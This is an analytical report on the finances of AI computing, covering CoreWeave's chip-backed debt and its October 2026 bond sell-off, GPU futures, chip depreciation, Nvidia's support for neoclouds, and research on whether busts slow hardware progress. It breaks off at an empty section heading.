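CME planned to start trading GPU futures on 5 October, but *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that CME would not get approval in time from the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Nodal Exchange had announced a competing plan in September. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that the regulator had received more than 100 responses to a request for comments on such contracts by 29 October.

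If trading starts, futures prices would give builders a better basis for their plans than today's rent. For example, a company considering a data centre for 2028 might build less if futures prices showed that traders expected rents to halve by then. That could dampen the cobweb cycle, but only if contracts that far ahead were actively traded, and traders may be no better than chip makers at predicting demand for AI in 2028.

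## The debts of AI cloud companies, 2023 to 2026

A fall in rents is most dangerous for companies that borrowed to buy their chips, because their loan payments stay the same. CoreWeave, one of the largest AI cloud companies, owed about $47 billion at the end of September 2026. In October its bonds fell to prices that investors associate with companies in serious trouble, although rents were still near their peak. Two months earlier, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, had told analysts that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026).

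### How a chip-backed loan works

An AI cloud company usually finds a customer before it borrows to buy chips. Suppose Meta agrees to rent a cluster of chips for five years. The cloud company sets up a subsidiary to own the chips and hold Meta's contract, and the subsidiary borrows most of the purchase price. Meta's rent goes into an account used only for that deal. The money covers the running costs and loan payments first, and the rest goes to the parent company. If the subsidiary stops paying the lender, the lender can take the chips.

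*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms of CoreWeave's seven loans of this kind. The loans finance 60 to 90 per cent of the cost of the equipment and charge interest at 2.25 to 13 percentage points above a benchmark rate. Borrowing is generally cheapest when the customer has excellent credit. Under one of the older loans, if a customer's contract is shortened or repriced, the repayments stay the same unless the lenders agree to reduce them, so CoreWeave would have to cover any shortfall from other funds.

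The size of the loan matters as much as the interest rate. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million to buy and $12 million a year to run, and rents for $40 million a year. The owner borrows at 9 per cent and repays the loan in five equal annual payments, after which the chips are worth nothing. The table compares loans covering 80 per cent and 50 per cent of the purchase price, in millions of dollars.

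| | 80% loan | 50% loan |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's own money | 20 | 50 |
| Annual rent after running costs | 28 | 28 |
| Annual loan payment | 20.6 | 12.9 |
| Left for the owner each year | 7.4 | 15.1 |
| Left each year if rent falls by 30 per cent | −4.6 | 3.1 |

In good times the larger loan is more attractive. The owner who takes it collects $37 million over five years on an investment of $20 million, while the owner with the smaller loan collects $76 million on $50 million. But if rent falls by 30 per cent at the start and stays there, the owner with the larger loan is short by $4.6 million a year and has to add money or default. The owner with the smaller loan also loses money, getting back only about $16 million of its $50 million, but it can still pay the lender, so it can keep the chips and wait for rents to recover.

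The owner with the 80 per cent loan runs short of money once rent falls by 19 per cent, and the owner with the 50 per cent loan does once it falls by 38 per cent. Neither fall would be extraordinary, since the one-year rent for an H100 fell by 44 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025. A fixed-rent contract protects both owners as long as the customer can pay, so they are most at risk if the contract ends before they have repaid their loans.

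### CoreWeave's growth

CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency mining company called Atlantic Crypto, according to Fortune (2025). It mined Ethereum with Nvidia's graphics cards and turned to AI after Ethereum stopped using miners. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) reports that the company's annual revenue grew from $15.8 million to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024.

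Chip-backed loans paid for much of this growth. In early 2023 executives at the investment company Blackstone debated whether to lend billions of dollars to CoreWeave, then a little-known data-centre developer, according to The Information's *How CoreWeave’s Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning*. Blackstone became one of its main lenders. By the end of 2024 CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion of debt backed by its assets, and in March 2025 it sold shares to the public for the first time.

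A few customers provided most of CoreWeave's revenue. Microsoft's share rose from 35 per cent in 2023 to 67 per cent in 2025. Future revenue should be less concentrated. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts the backlog, the revenue customers have contracted to pay in future, at $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, with no customer accounting for more than 35 per cent of it. A year earlier, one customer had accounted for 85 per cent. The average contract had also lengthened from four years to five.

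The table shows how CoreWeave's interest bill grew with its business. The figures come from CoreWeave (2026), Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) and trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Interest | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $1.21 billion | $267 million | $290 million |
| September 2025 | $1.37 billion | $310 million | $110 million |
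| June 2026 | $2.58 billion | $640 million | $626 million |
| September 2026 | $3.66 billion | $846 million | $709 million |

Interest was between 22 and 25 per cent of revenue in each of these quarters. CoreWeave's debt more than doubled, from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $46.9 billion nine months later.

Despite its losses, CoreWeave earned enough in rent to cover its interest. In the quarter to June 2026 it earned $1.5 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay, more than twice its interest bill. But it also spent $6.4 billion on equipment and buildings and repaid $3.9 billion of debt. It could do this only by borrowing another $13.5 billion, so its plans depended on lenders continuing to lend.

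### The fall of the bonds

Besides its chip-backed loans, CoreWeave sells unsecured bonds, which give investors a claim on the parent company but not on any particular chips. In April 2026 it sold $2.75 billion of them at 9.75 per cent interest. On 14 October they were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). A buyer who paid $810 for a $1,000 bond would receive $97.50 a year in interest, or 12 per cent of the purchase price, and gain $190 when CoreWeave repaid the full $1,000. The total yield was more than 15 per cent a year.

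The annual cost of insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default also rose, from about $547,000 at the end of June to about $881,000 on 12 October. Later that week it reached about $1.2 million, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

No single event explains the timing. Phillips and Peck (2026) note in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that an unexpectedly high inflation figure had pushed up interest rates on government debt that morning. The day before, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had posted a chart of CoreWeave's bond yields that spread widely online. Investors were also becoming more selective. Between early May and mid-October, the extra interest over government debt on the riskiest company bonds rose from 9 to 12.7 percentage points, while the average for all junk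 bonds (bonds with low credit ratings) was 3.2 points.

CoreWeave's shares fell by 15.5 per cent on 14 October and by more than 40 per cent over the month. Deutscher (2026), in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*, reports that shares in the AI data-centre companies TeraWulf and Hut 8 fell by more than 10 per cent that day. So did shares in Dell, which sells servers to neoclouds. Investors evidently thought that expensive credit could reduce orders for hardware. The sell-off came about three weeks before rents for H200s peaked, so falling rents can't have caused it.

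When the price of an old bond falls, CoreWeave still pays 9.75 per cent interest on it, but may have to pay a higher rate on its next loan. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave has to repay $11 billion of debt in 2027, and between 43 and 62 per cent of that is outside the chip-backed loans, which it repays from rental income. If CoreWeave had to replace the larger amount, $6.8 billion, at 15 per cent instead of 9.75, it would pay about $360 million more in interest each year.

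### CoreWeave's reply

Intrator told his staff that there would be times when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally", and that the backlog more than supported the company's debts. Evan Schlossman, whose fund owns CoreWeave shares, offers a similar defence in *CoreWeave investor explains* (Edwards, 2026). He points out that customers have signed take-or-pay contracts, so they owe the rent even if they leave the chips idle.

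At the end of June, customers had committed $103.7 billion under these contracts, with about $42.5 billion (41 per cent) due by the end of 2028. In the second quarter, CoreWeave kept 59 cents of each dollar of revenue before interest, depreciation and similar costs. At that rate, the $103.7 billion would leave about $61 billion to cover $35.6 billion of debt and the interest on it. The contracts therefore look large enough to repay what CoreWeave owed at the time.

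But CoreWeave can't collect most of that backlog without first buying more chips. It expects capital spending of $37–39 billion in 2026, and it will have to repay the loans for that equipment from the same backlog. It also depends on other companies to finish buildings on time. In November 2025, it lowered its revenue forecast for the year by up to $200 million and its spending forecast by about $8 billion because one developer was late, according to Fortune (2025). The customer agreed to extend the contract, so CoreWeave kept the sale, but a less patient customer might have used the delay to leave.

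The defence is also stronger for some customers than for others. Microsoft is very unlikely to go bankrupt, but OpenAI, another major customer, relies on investors to fund much of its spending. CoreWeave's three largest customers provided 72 per cent of its revenue in the second quarter, so CoreWeave would struggle to replace any of them quickly.

In November CoreWeave said it would not sell more unsecured bonds at current yields. It planned to rely instead on chip-backed loans, supplier credit and customers' advance payments, which it expected to bring in about $9 billion within three months. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that a new loan would cost 7 to 7.5 per cent, about half the yield on the bonds. Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, attributes the low rate to Meta, a richer company whose contract would repay the loan.

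On 7 December CoreWeave announced $9.5 billion in financing, including a $4.3 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, found that the terms had worsened. The interest rate on the new loan is 3 percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 2.25 for CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan in March, which was also backed by a contract with Meta.

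Another $3 billion came from Jane Street, a trading firm that is also a CoreWeave customer. For each $60, it received one share and a warrant, which is the right to buy another share for $95 at any time until late 2031. CoreWeave described the $60 price as a 25 per cent premium to the market price of about $48. But Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the warrant is worth $18 to $32, which would put the price of the share at $28 to $42. The sale let CoreWeave avoid borrowing at 15 per cent, but its existing shareholders bore much of the cost.

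### Less credit for smaller companies

Smaller AI cloud companies have fewer customers like Meta to borrow against. Several have postponed selling shares to the public, including Firmus, an Australian company that Nvidia backs. *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), from the financial blog Second Order by TKN, reports that Nebius, a smaller competitor of CoreWeave, took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the junk-bond market to reopen.

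Such a bridge loan is meant to last only until the borrower finds a longer one. In the earlier example, the cluster earns $28 million after running costs in its first year. If the $80 million loan were due at the end of that year, the owner would need a new lender even if every chip were in use. A short loan therefore exposes a company to changes in the credit market as well as in the market for chips.

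Lenders can also lend a smaller share of the equipment's price. A company with $300 million of its own money can buy $3 billion of equipment with 90 per cent loans, but only $1 billion with 70 per cent loans. CoreWeave's March loan covers up to 90 per cent of the equipment, while its newest loan at the time of the sell-off covered 70 per cent. This is weak evidence that lenders became more cautious, because CoreWeave arranged both loans before October and the creditworthiness of the customers may explain the difference. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that investors were still comfortable financing AI projects but wanted more compensation.

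Elon Musk was more pessimistic. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. His company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds and, by his account, had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs, so it would benefit if their customers lost confidence in them.

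The research firm Gartner, cited by Edwards, forecasts that 80 per cent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030 because their revenue won't cover their costs. If there are 200 now, about 40 would remain. Even after that consolidation, there would be far more neoclouds than DRAM makers.

These are forecasts, and the deals completed so far are modest. DigitalOcean bought Paperspace, a small GPU cloud, in 2023, and Lightning AI merged with Voltage Park in January 2026, both before the squeeze. CoreWeave has bought several software companies, including Weights & Biases, but those purchases don't reduce the number of companies renting out chips. Its largest attempted purchase, of the data-centre owner Core Scientific, failed in 2025. No major AI cloud company appears to have gone bankrupt by early December 2026.

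If an AI cloud company fails, its customers may notice little at first. An adviser quoted by Kulp (2026), in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, expects the data centres to keep running under new owners, who would probably change the prices. Feeley thinks buyers would pay mainly for sites with working power connections and value the chips as ageing stock. Bitcoin mining companies were valued the same way, but their chips were useless for AI, whereas used Nvidia chips can be reused immediately.

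### How long a chip lasts

The disagreement over CoreWeave's finances is partly about how many years an AI chip stays useful. In 2025 CoreWeave and Google spread the cost of their servers over six years and Nebius over four, while Amazon had shortened the period to five years for some of its equipment. The investor Michael Burry objected that companies were lengthening the useful life of equipment in their accounts even though Nvidia released better chips every two or three years.

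CoreWeave recorded $1.39 billion of depreciation in the quarter to June 2026. The table shows roughly how a shorter equipment life would have changed its accounts, assuming all of that depreciation was for equipment with a six-year life. The figures are before tax, and they overstate the effect because some of the depreciation is for assets that last longer.

| Useful life | Quarterly depreciation | Net loss |
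|---|---|---|
| Six years | $1.39 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Five years | $1.67 billion | $0.91 billion |
| Four years | $2.09 billion | $1.32 billion |

Assuming a longer useful life for its chips makes an AI cloud company look more profitable, which helps it sell shares and bonds. Some of CoreWeave's loans also cap the debt at a share of the chips' depreciated cost.

Feeley argues that chips lose value faster than their owners repay the loans on them. He cites the H100 composite index, which fell by about 57 per cent between late 2023 and October 2025. That period ends close to the lowest point, and rents rose steeply afterwards. The one-year H100 rent had been falling by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate it would have reached roughly $1.50 an hour by April 2026. Instead it was $2.40, about the same as two years earlier.

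Even the old trend would have supported a six-year life in the sense that the chip would still have been worth running. If rent started at $3.05 an hour and fell by 21 per cent a year, it would be 94 cents in the sixth year, which would more than cover electricity and upkeep if they cost 30 cents an hour.

But after those running costs, the chip would earn 70 per cent of its six-year total in the first three years, while its owner would have written off only half its cost. A lender who then valued the chip at half its purchase price would be relying on the remaining 30 per cent of its earnings. The assumption that a chip loses the same value every year may therefore be more misleading than the length of its assumed useful life.

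The 2026 rebound makes a six-year life for chips look more reasonable, and CoreWeave says it will keep running chips from 2020 alongside the newest ones. But old chips were valuable in 2026 largely because customers couldn't get new ones. When electricity and data-centre space are scarce, an owner may also replace a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same power. The six-year assumption hasn't yet had its most important test, because H100s haven't been through a period when Blackwell chips were plentiful.

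### Nvidia's support for its customers

Nvidia helps its customers pay for chips in several ways, the simplest of which is buying their shares. In January 2026 it invested $2 billion in CoreWeave at $87.20 a share. By 4 December the shares had fallen to about $48, giving Nvidia a paper loss of roughly $900 million. It has also invested in AI laboratories, and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

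Nvidia also rents computing from the companies that buy its chips, including IREN. In September 2025 it promised to pay for CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't take, under an agreement that runs until April 2032 and had an initial value of $6.3 billion. In late 2025 it disclosed that it had also guaranteed up to $860 million of one partner's data-centre lease payments. A contract or guarantee from Nvidia works much like one from Meta, because lenders then rely on Nvidia's credit instead of the neocloud's.

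Nvidia can afford much larger losses on its customers than Lucent or Nortel could. If CoreWeave spent all of Nvidia's $2 billion investment on Nvidia's chips and its shares then became worthless, Nvidia would lose only the $500 million it cost to make the chips, given its gross margin of about 75 per cent. During a shortage it would lose the full $2 billion, because it could have sold the same chips to someone else, but even that is less than 2 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

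The greater danger is that Nvidia would suffer these losses at the same time. If demand for computing fell, Nvidia would have to pay for neoclouds' spare capacity, their shares would be worth less, and more of them might default on debts it had guaranteed. They would also stop buying chips. Data-centre customers other than the hyperscalers accounted for $47.5 billion of Nvidia's revenue in that quarter, far more than any of these commitments. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* discusses how many young cloud companies Nvidia can support. That number depends more on whether the companies would buy Nvidia's chips without its help than on how much cash Nvidia has.

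Nvidia also has a competitive reason to support the neoclouds. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, while most neoclouds rent out Nvidia's, so keeping the neoclouds in business gives Nvidia customers who are less likely to replace its chips with their own. But if Nvidia supports companies that would otherwise fail, it may prolong a glut, as the rescue of Hynix probably did in memory chips.

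### Who would bear the losses

The table breaks down CoreWeave's debt at the end of September, using Cape Fear Advisors' figures. The amount for bonds is an estimate, equal to the total minus the other debts. It includes convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares.

| Lenders | Amount owed | Where repayment comes from first |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders on the seven chip-backed loans | $17.6 billion | The rent and chips in each deal |
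| Equipment suppliers | $6.9 billion | The parent company |
| Banks, through a credit line | $1.2 billion | The parent company |
| Holders of bonds and convertible notes | About $21 billion | The parent company |

Shareholders would lose first. Among the lenders, the parent's bondholders are in a weak position because the subsidiaries have to pay their own lenders before they send anything to the parent. The parent has also guaranteed most of the chip-backed loans. If the chips in one deal didn't sell for enough to repay the loan, that lender could demand the rest from the parent and compete with the bondholders for the parent's money.

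In the earlier example, the owner with an 80 per cent loan still owes $66.6 million after one year. If the customer then fails and the chips sell for $50 million, the lender loses $16.6 million unless the parent has guaranteed the loan and can pay. A lender who had advanced only 50 per cent would be owed $41.6 million and would recover all of it.

If CoreWeave failed, some companies that never lent it money would also suffer. At the end of June it had $16.3 billion of future lease payments on its books, mainly to owners of data centres. One of these landlords, Applied Digital, borrowed $1.59 billion to build a site for CoreWeave (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). If CoreWeave stopped paying rent, Applied Digital would need another tenant to repay its own lenders. Customers had also paid CoreWeave $9.7 billion for computing it hadn't yet delivered.

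Much of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. In December 2025, the Bank of England said that AI infrastructure might cost more than $5 trillion over five years and that outside investors, mostly lenders, would supply about half. The investment firm Carlyle estimates that private credit could provide around $1 trillion.

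Private credit funds raise much of their money from pension funds and insurers, so losses could eventually reach pension savers and policyholders. Brannin McBee, a co-founder of CoreWeave, told the *Financial Times* in October that he wanted to borrow more from insurers because their access to capital "is unlimited". Insurers can hold a loan for years without needing the money back, which makes forced sales less likely. But the risk is hard to spread, because a fund that lends to ten neoclouds may still depend on Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI to pay most of the rent.

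## Whether busts slow improvement in hardware

A bust may affect the best AI chip on sale, performance per dollar, and total installed computing power differently. The best chip could keep improving as fast as before while companies install far fewer chips. A bust could also make chips cheaper for a year or two while slowing the research behind the next ones.

### How fast AI hardware is improving

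The speed of AI chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training models, has grown by 36 per cent a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. This trend covers many chips, so it is only a rough guide to the best chip. It also leaves out the speed gained by using numbers with fewer bits, which take less work to multiply.

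Performance per dollar has grown faster. Epoch AI, a research group, took the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided their combined peak performance by their total cost. The trend was growth of 49 per cent a year after inflation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 per cent.

Performance per dollar improved by about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Older models gained much less. A dollar spent on H100s bought only 25 per cent more performance in late 2025 than in early 2023, partly because of inflation. If a bust delayed a new generation of chips by a year, there could be almost no progress that year.

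| Chip | Performance per dollar in late 2025 (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 |

The Google and Amazon chips look better partly because Epoch AI prices them at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, a GB300 costs Nvidia about a quarter of its selling price. It would score about 9 if valued at that cost.

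The GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016. That is also a gain of about 49 per cent a year over nine years, so the two cryptocurrency busts had no obvious effect on the long-run rate. These figures use peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and the prices of chips instead of whole servers. They also end before most of the recent rise in memory prices.

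Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, spending must have grown about 1.7-fold, so extra money contributed slightly more than better chips did. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so growth in raw capacity understates how much more work the hardware can do.

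### If spending halved

Suppose spending on AI chips has been growing by 50 per cent a year and performance per dollar by 40 per cent. Each year, companies then add 2.1 times as much computing power as they did the year before. If they added 1 unit this year and have never retired a chip, they have about 1.9 units installed. The table compares continued growth with a bust in which spending halves and stays at that level.

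| | Added in year 1 | Added in year 2 | Installed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 2.10 | 4.41 | 8.4 |
| Spending halves | 0.70 | 0.98 | 3.6 |
| Spending halves and progress slows to 20 per cent a year | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3.2 |

Even in the last row, installed computing power grows by about 70 per cent in two years. Most of the difference from the first row comes from lower spending. The effect of slower progress builds up more slowly. A dollar buys 27 per cent less computing power after two years than it would have at the old rate of progress, and half as much after four and a half years.

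Slower progress is also harder to reverse. If spending jumped back to its old path, companies could soon buy as many chips as before, but the chips would still be worse until research caught up.

The table also leaves out falling prices. If Nvidia had to halve its prices, its gross margin would fall from about 75 to 50 per cent. A dollar would immediately buy twice as much performance, a gain that takes 1.7 years at the recent rate of progress. Buyers who had halved their spending could still buy as many chips as before. A bust could raise performance per dollar for a while, but Nvidia's gross profit on each chip would fall by two-thirds, leaving less money for research.

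### Research spending in recessions

Companies tend to do less research in a slump, even though in theory engineers and factories with few orders have more time to try something new. In *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, Barlevy (2005) examined American data from 1954 to 2002 and found that growth in research spending, the number of research staff, or both slowed in almost every recession.

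Barlevy tested whether companies cut research because they couldn't borrow. He looked separately at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash and at those with a net worth of at least $150 million. Their research followed the economy even more closely than other companies' did, so a shortage of credit can't be the whole explanation.

Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, argues that companies are short-sighted because rivals will build on their ideas. Suppose a new product costs 100 to develop in a boom and 80 in a slump, earns 70 a year in a boom and 45 in a slump, and each phase lasts two years. If rivals catch up after two years, launching at the start of a boom yields a profit of 40, compared with 10 at the start of a slump. If rivals take four years, the product earns 230 either way, so launching at the start of a slump is more profitable, yielding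 150 instead of 130.

Nvidia replaces its AI chips every 12 to 18 months, so the profits from any one design are short-lived, as in the first case. But the example leaves out development time. A GPU takes a few years to design, so a company that starts designing one in a slump may have it ready for the next boom. Barlevy's argument is therefore probably weaker for chips than for products that a company can launch quickly.

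*Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) found a larger role for credit. The study followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms with good access to credit did more research when business was bad, while firms short of credit did less. This difference appeared only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer lenders.

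The studies disagree about what companies with plenty of money do in a slump. Part of the reason may be how they identify such companies, since $50 million in cash is not much for a company with a large research budget. The data also have problems. In *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited*, van Ophem, Giersbergen and colleagues (2019) criticise a later American study by Fabrizio and Tsolmon for counting missing research figures as zero, which created false jumps in spending.

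Some hardware companies have increased research spending during busts, while others have cut it. Nvidia had plenty of cash and increased its spending through both cryptocurrency-mining busts. JDS Uniphase had little debt but still halved its spending after 2001, when its customers already had more fibre than they could use for years. A company's expectations of future demand may affect its research spending as much as its access to money does.

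### Whether fewer competitors means slower progress

Busts can also slow progress by reducing competition. The best evidence comes from hard disk drives, where the number of makers fell from a dozen to three in 20 years. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, built a model in which a company can buy a rival, invest in better technology, stay as it is or leave the industry. They estimated the cost of each choice from the industry's history between 1996 and 2016, then simulated what would have happened under different merger rules.

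A company's incentive to innovate rose with the number of competitors up to four or five, and then levelled off. According to an article for LSE Business Review, a strong company is hardly affected by one more weak rival, and a weak company in a crowded market expects to leave soon, so it doesn't invest.

The table gives some results from slides that Igami and Uetake (2019) presented before publication. A limit of three means that regulators block any merger once only three companies are left, which is close to American practice.

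| Regulators block mergers once this many companies are left | Mergers | Other exits | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all mergers allowed) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 50.5 |

Allowing every merger reduced innovation by 7 per cent compared with a limit of three. A limit of six raised it by only 3 per cent, because many companies that could no longer merge went out of business instead. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that the limit of three was close to the best for society.

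Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about computer processors. They modelled Intel and AMD from 1993 to 2004, including customers' decisions about when to replace their computers. In the model, processors would have improved 4.2 per cent faster if AMD had never existed. Prices would have been 50 per cent higher, so customers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off.

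Without AMD, Intel would have innovated faster because processors last for years. In 2004, 82 per cent of computer purchases were replacements, so even as a monopoly Intel would have had to persuade people that a new processor was worth buying. Higher prices would also have let it earn more from each improvement. With enough first-time buyers, however, Intel could have made sales without improving its chips much, and it would have innovated more slowly as a monopoly than in competition with AMD.

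This may explain why the studies disagree. People seldom replace a computer to get a better disk drive, so a disk-drive monopoly has less reason to improve its product. Igami and Uetake note that new processors and operating systems drove computer sales.

If each year's purchases of AI chips add 2.1 times as much computing power as the previous year's and chips last five years, the chips due for retirement provide only about 2 per cent as much computing power as the new ones. Nearly all sales are therefore for expansion rather than replacement, which is unusual, and by Goettler and Gordon's argument, competition should matter a great deal. In a bust, Nvidia would depend more on replacement sales and would have to compete with its own older chips, so it would have a reason to innovate even if its rivals had failed.

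Both effects are small. If AI chips lost 7 per cent of their innovation, as disk drives did in the simulation without merger rules, performance per dollar might grow by 37 per cent a year instead of 40. Goettler and Gordon's model also implies that extra research spending produces surprisingly little progress. Without AMD, Intel would have spent $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice what the two companies spent together, for only 4.2 per cent more progress. If AI chips are similar, even a large cut in research spending would slow progress only modestly. But both results come from simulations of industries in fairly normal times, and neither model includes a collapse in demand that forces several companies to cut research at once.

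### Start-ups with unusual chips

Large companies usually improve designs they already sell, so a radical new chip often has to come from a start-up. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, studied 12,285 American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They compared start-ups that first raised money in quarters when many others were also doing so with those that did in quieter quarters.

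A start-up from a busy quarter had a 35 per cent chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20 per cent for one from a quiet quarter. But among start-ups that later went public, those from busy quarters were worth about $54 million more at the time. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Investors seem to have taken bigger risks in good times rather than simply become careless, since carelessness should have made the successes worse too.

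Investors may put in more money during booms because exciting but risky technologies happen to be available. To separate this from the effect of the money itself, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount that buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds buy established companies, but pension funds and universities often make a single decision about how much to invest in buyout and venture funds. When venture investors had more money for this unrelated reason, they still backed riskier companies. A bust would therefore probably stop the most unusual chip projects first, even if sensible ones could still raise money.

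Several AI chip start-ups began around 2016, when investors were enthusiastic about the field. Nvidia's chips keep most of their data in separate memory, and three of the start-ups tried to avoid the delay this causes by putting much more memory on the processor itself:

- Graphcore, in Britain, divided its chip into more than a thousand small processors, each with its own memory.
- Groq, in California, used software to plan every movement of data in advance, so that the chip never had to wait for data to arrive.
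- Cerebras, also in California, made a single chip from almost an entire wafer, so that data seldom had to leave it.

Graphcore raised about $700 million, and investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. But in 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost more than $200 million. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than its investors had put in.

Groq was worth $6.9 billion in September 2025. Three months later, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its founder and other senior staff, who had designed a rival to Nvidia's chips. Groq continued as a separate company without them.

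Cerebras got 87 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2024 from one customer, the Emirati company G42. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras over three years, and the next month investors valued Cerebras at $23 billion.

One cheap sale and two large successes fit the wide range of results that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, though three well-known companies are a poor sample. Wave Computing, another AI chip start-up, went bankrupt in 2020. Intel bought Nervana in 2016 and abandoned Nervana's chips less than four years later.

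Graphcore failed while demand for AI chips was soaring. Most AI programmers used Nvidia's software, and few customers wanted to rewrite their programs for a chip that might be discontinued. The boom didn't solve that problem, but it gave Cerebras and Groq time to find customers. Cerebras lost $127 million on revenue of $79 million in 2023. If investors had lost interest in AI that year, Cerebras might well have closed before OpenAI needed its chips.

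### Who pays for better chip-making machines

Every advanced AI chip depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines use light to project circuit patterns onto wafers. In 2012 ASML was developing machines that used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength allows finer patterns. It was also under pressure to build machines for wafers 450 millimetres across, which were meant to replace the 300-millimetre standard.

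Both projects were expensive, and ASML's income was unstable. When chip makers stopped expanding in 2009, its sales fell by 46 per cent. It cut research by only about 10 per cent, but a longer slump would have been harder to survive without deeper cuts.

ASML therefore asked its largest customers to share the cost. Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised €1.38 billion for research over five years, or about €276 million a year, equal to nearly half of ASML's 2012 research budget. They also bought 23 per cent of ASML's shares for €3.85 billion, but ASML passed that money on to its other shareholders rather than spending it on research.

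The customers that helped fund ASML's EUV machines got no exclusive right to them. Intel provided 60 per cent of the customers' research money, but TSMC and Samsung were using EUV in large-scale production by 2019, about four years before Intel. The investment was still worthwhile for the industry, since nobody else makes EUV machines. ASML would probably have finished them without the customers' money, though perhaps later. The company puts the total cost of developing EUV at more than €6 billion, several times what the customers contributed.

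The larger wafers never arrived, even though Intel had set aside two-thirds of its research contribution for them. ASML paused its work on them in late 2013, and an industry consortium in New York state gave up a few years later.

A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one. Many steps treat the whole wafer at once, so they would cost much less per chip. The cost of lithography per chip would fall little, because the machine exposes one small area at a time. Suppose the other steps cost 40 per cent more on the larger wafer, while lithography costs 2.25 times as much. If lithography is a quarter of the original cost, each chip becomes 28 per cent cheaper to make. If it is half, the saving is only 19 per cent. Lithography was becoming a larger part of the cost, which weakened the case for larger wafers.

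Past busts also made equipment makers reluctant to develop machines for 450-millimetre wafers. They had developed machines for 300-millimetre wafers in the 1990s, but chip makers postponed orders during the slumps of 1998 and 2001, and the equipment makers had to wait years to recover their costs. By 2013 only a few chip makers were large enough to use 450-millimetre wafers, so losing one customer could have ruined the project.

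But the chip makers had other reasons to hesitate. Intel had spare factory space because people were buying fewer computers. Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research at TSMC, later said that TSMC withdrew its support because larger wafers would have given Intel and Samsung an advantage. Busts probably contributed to the decision, but the project might have failed without them.

### Whether rich buyers would keep paying

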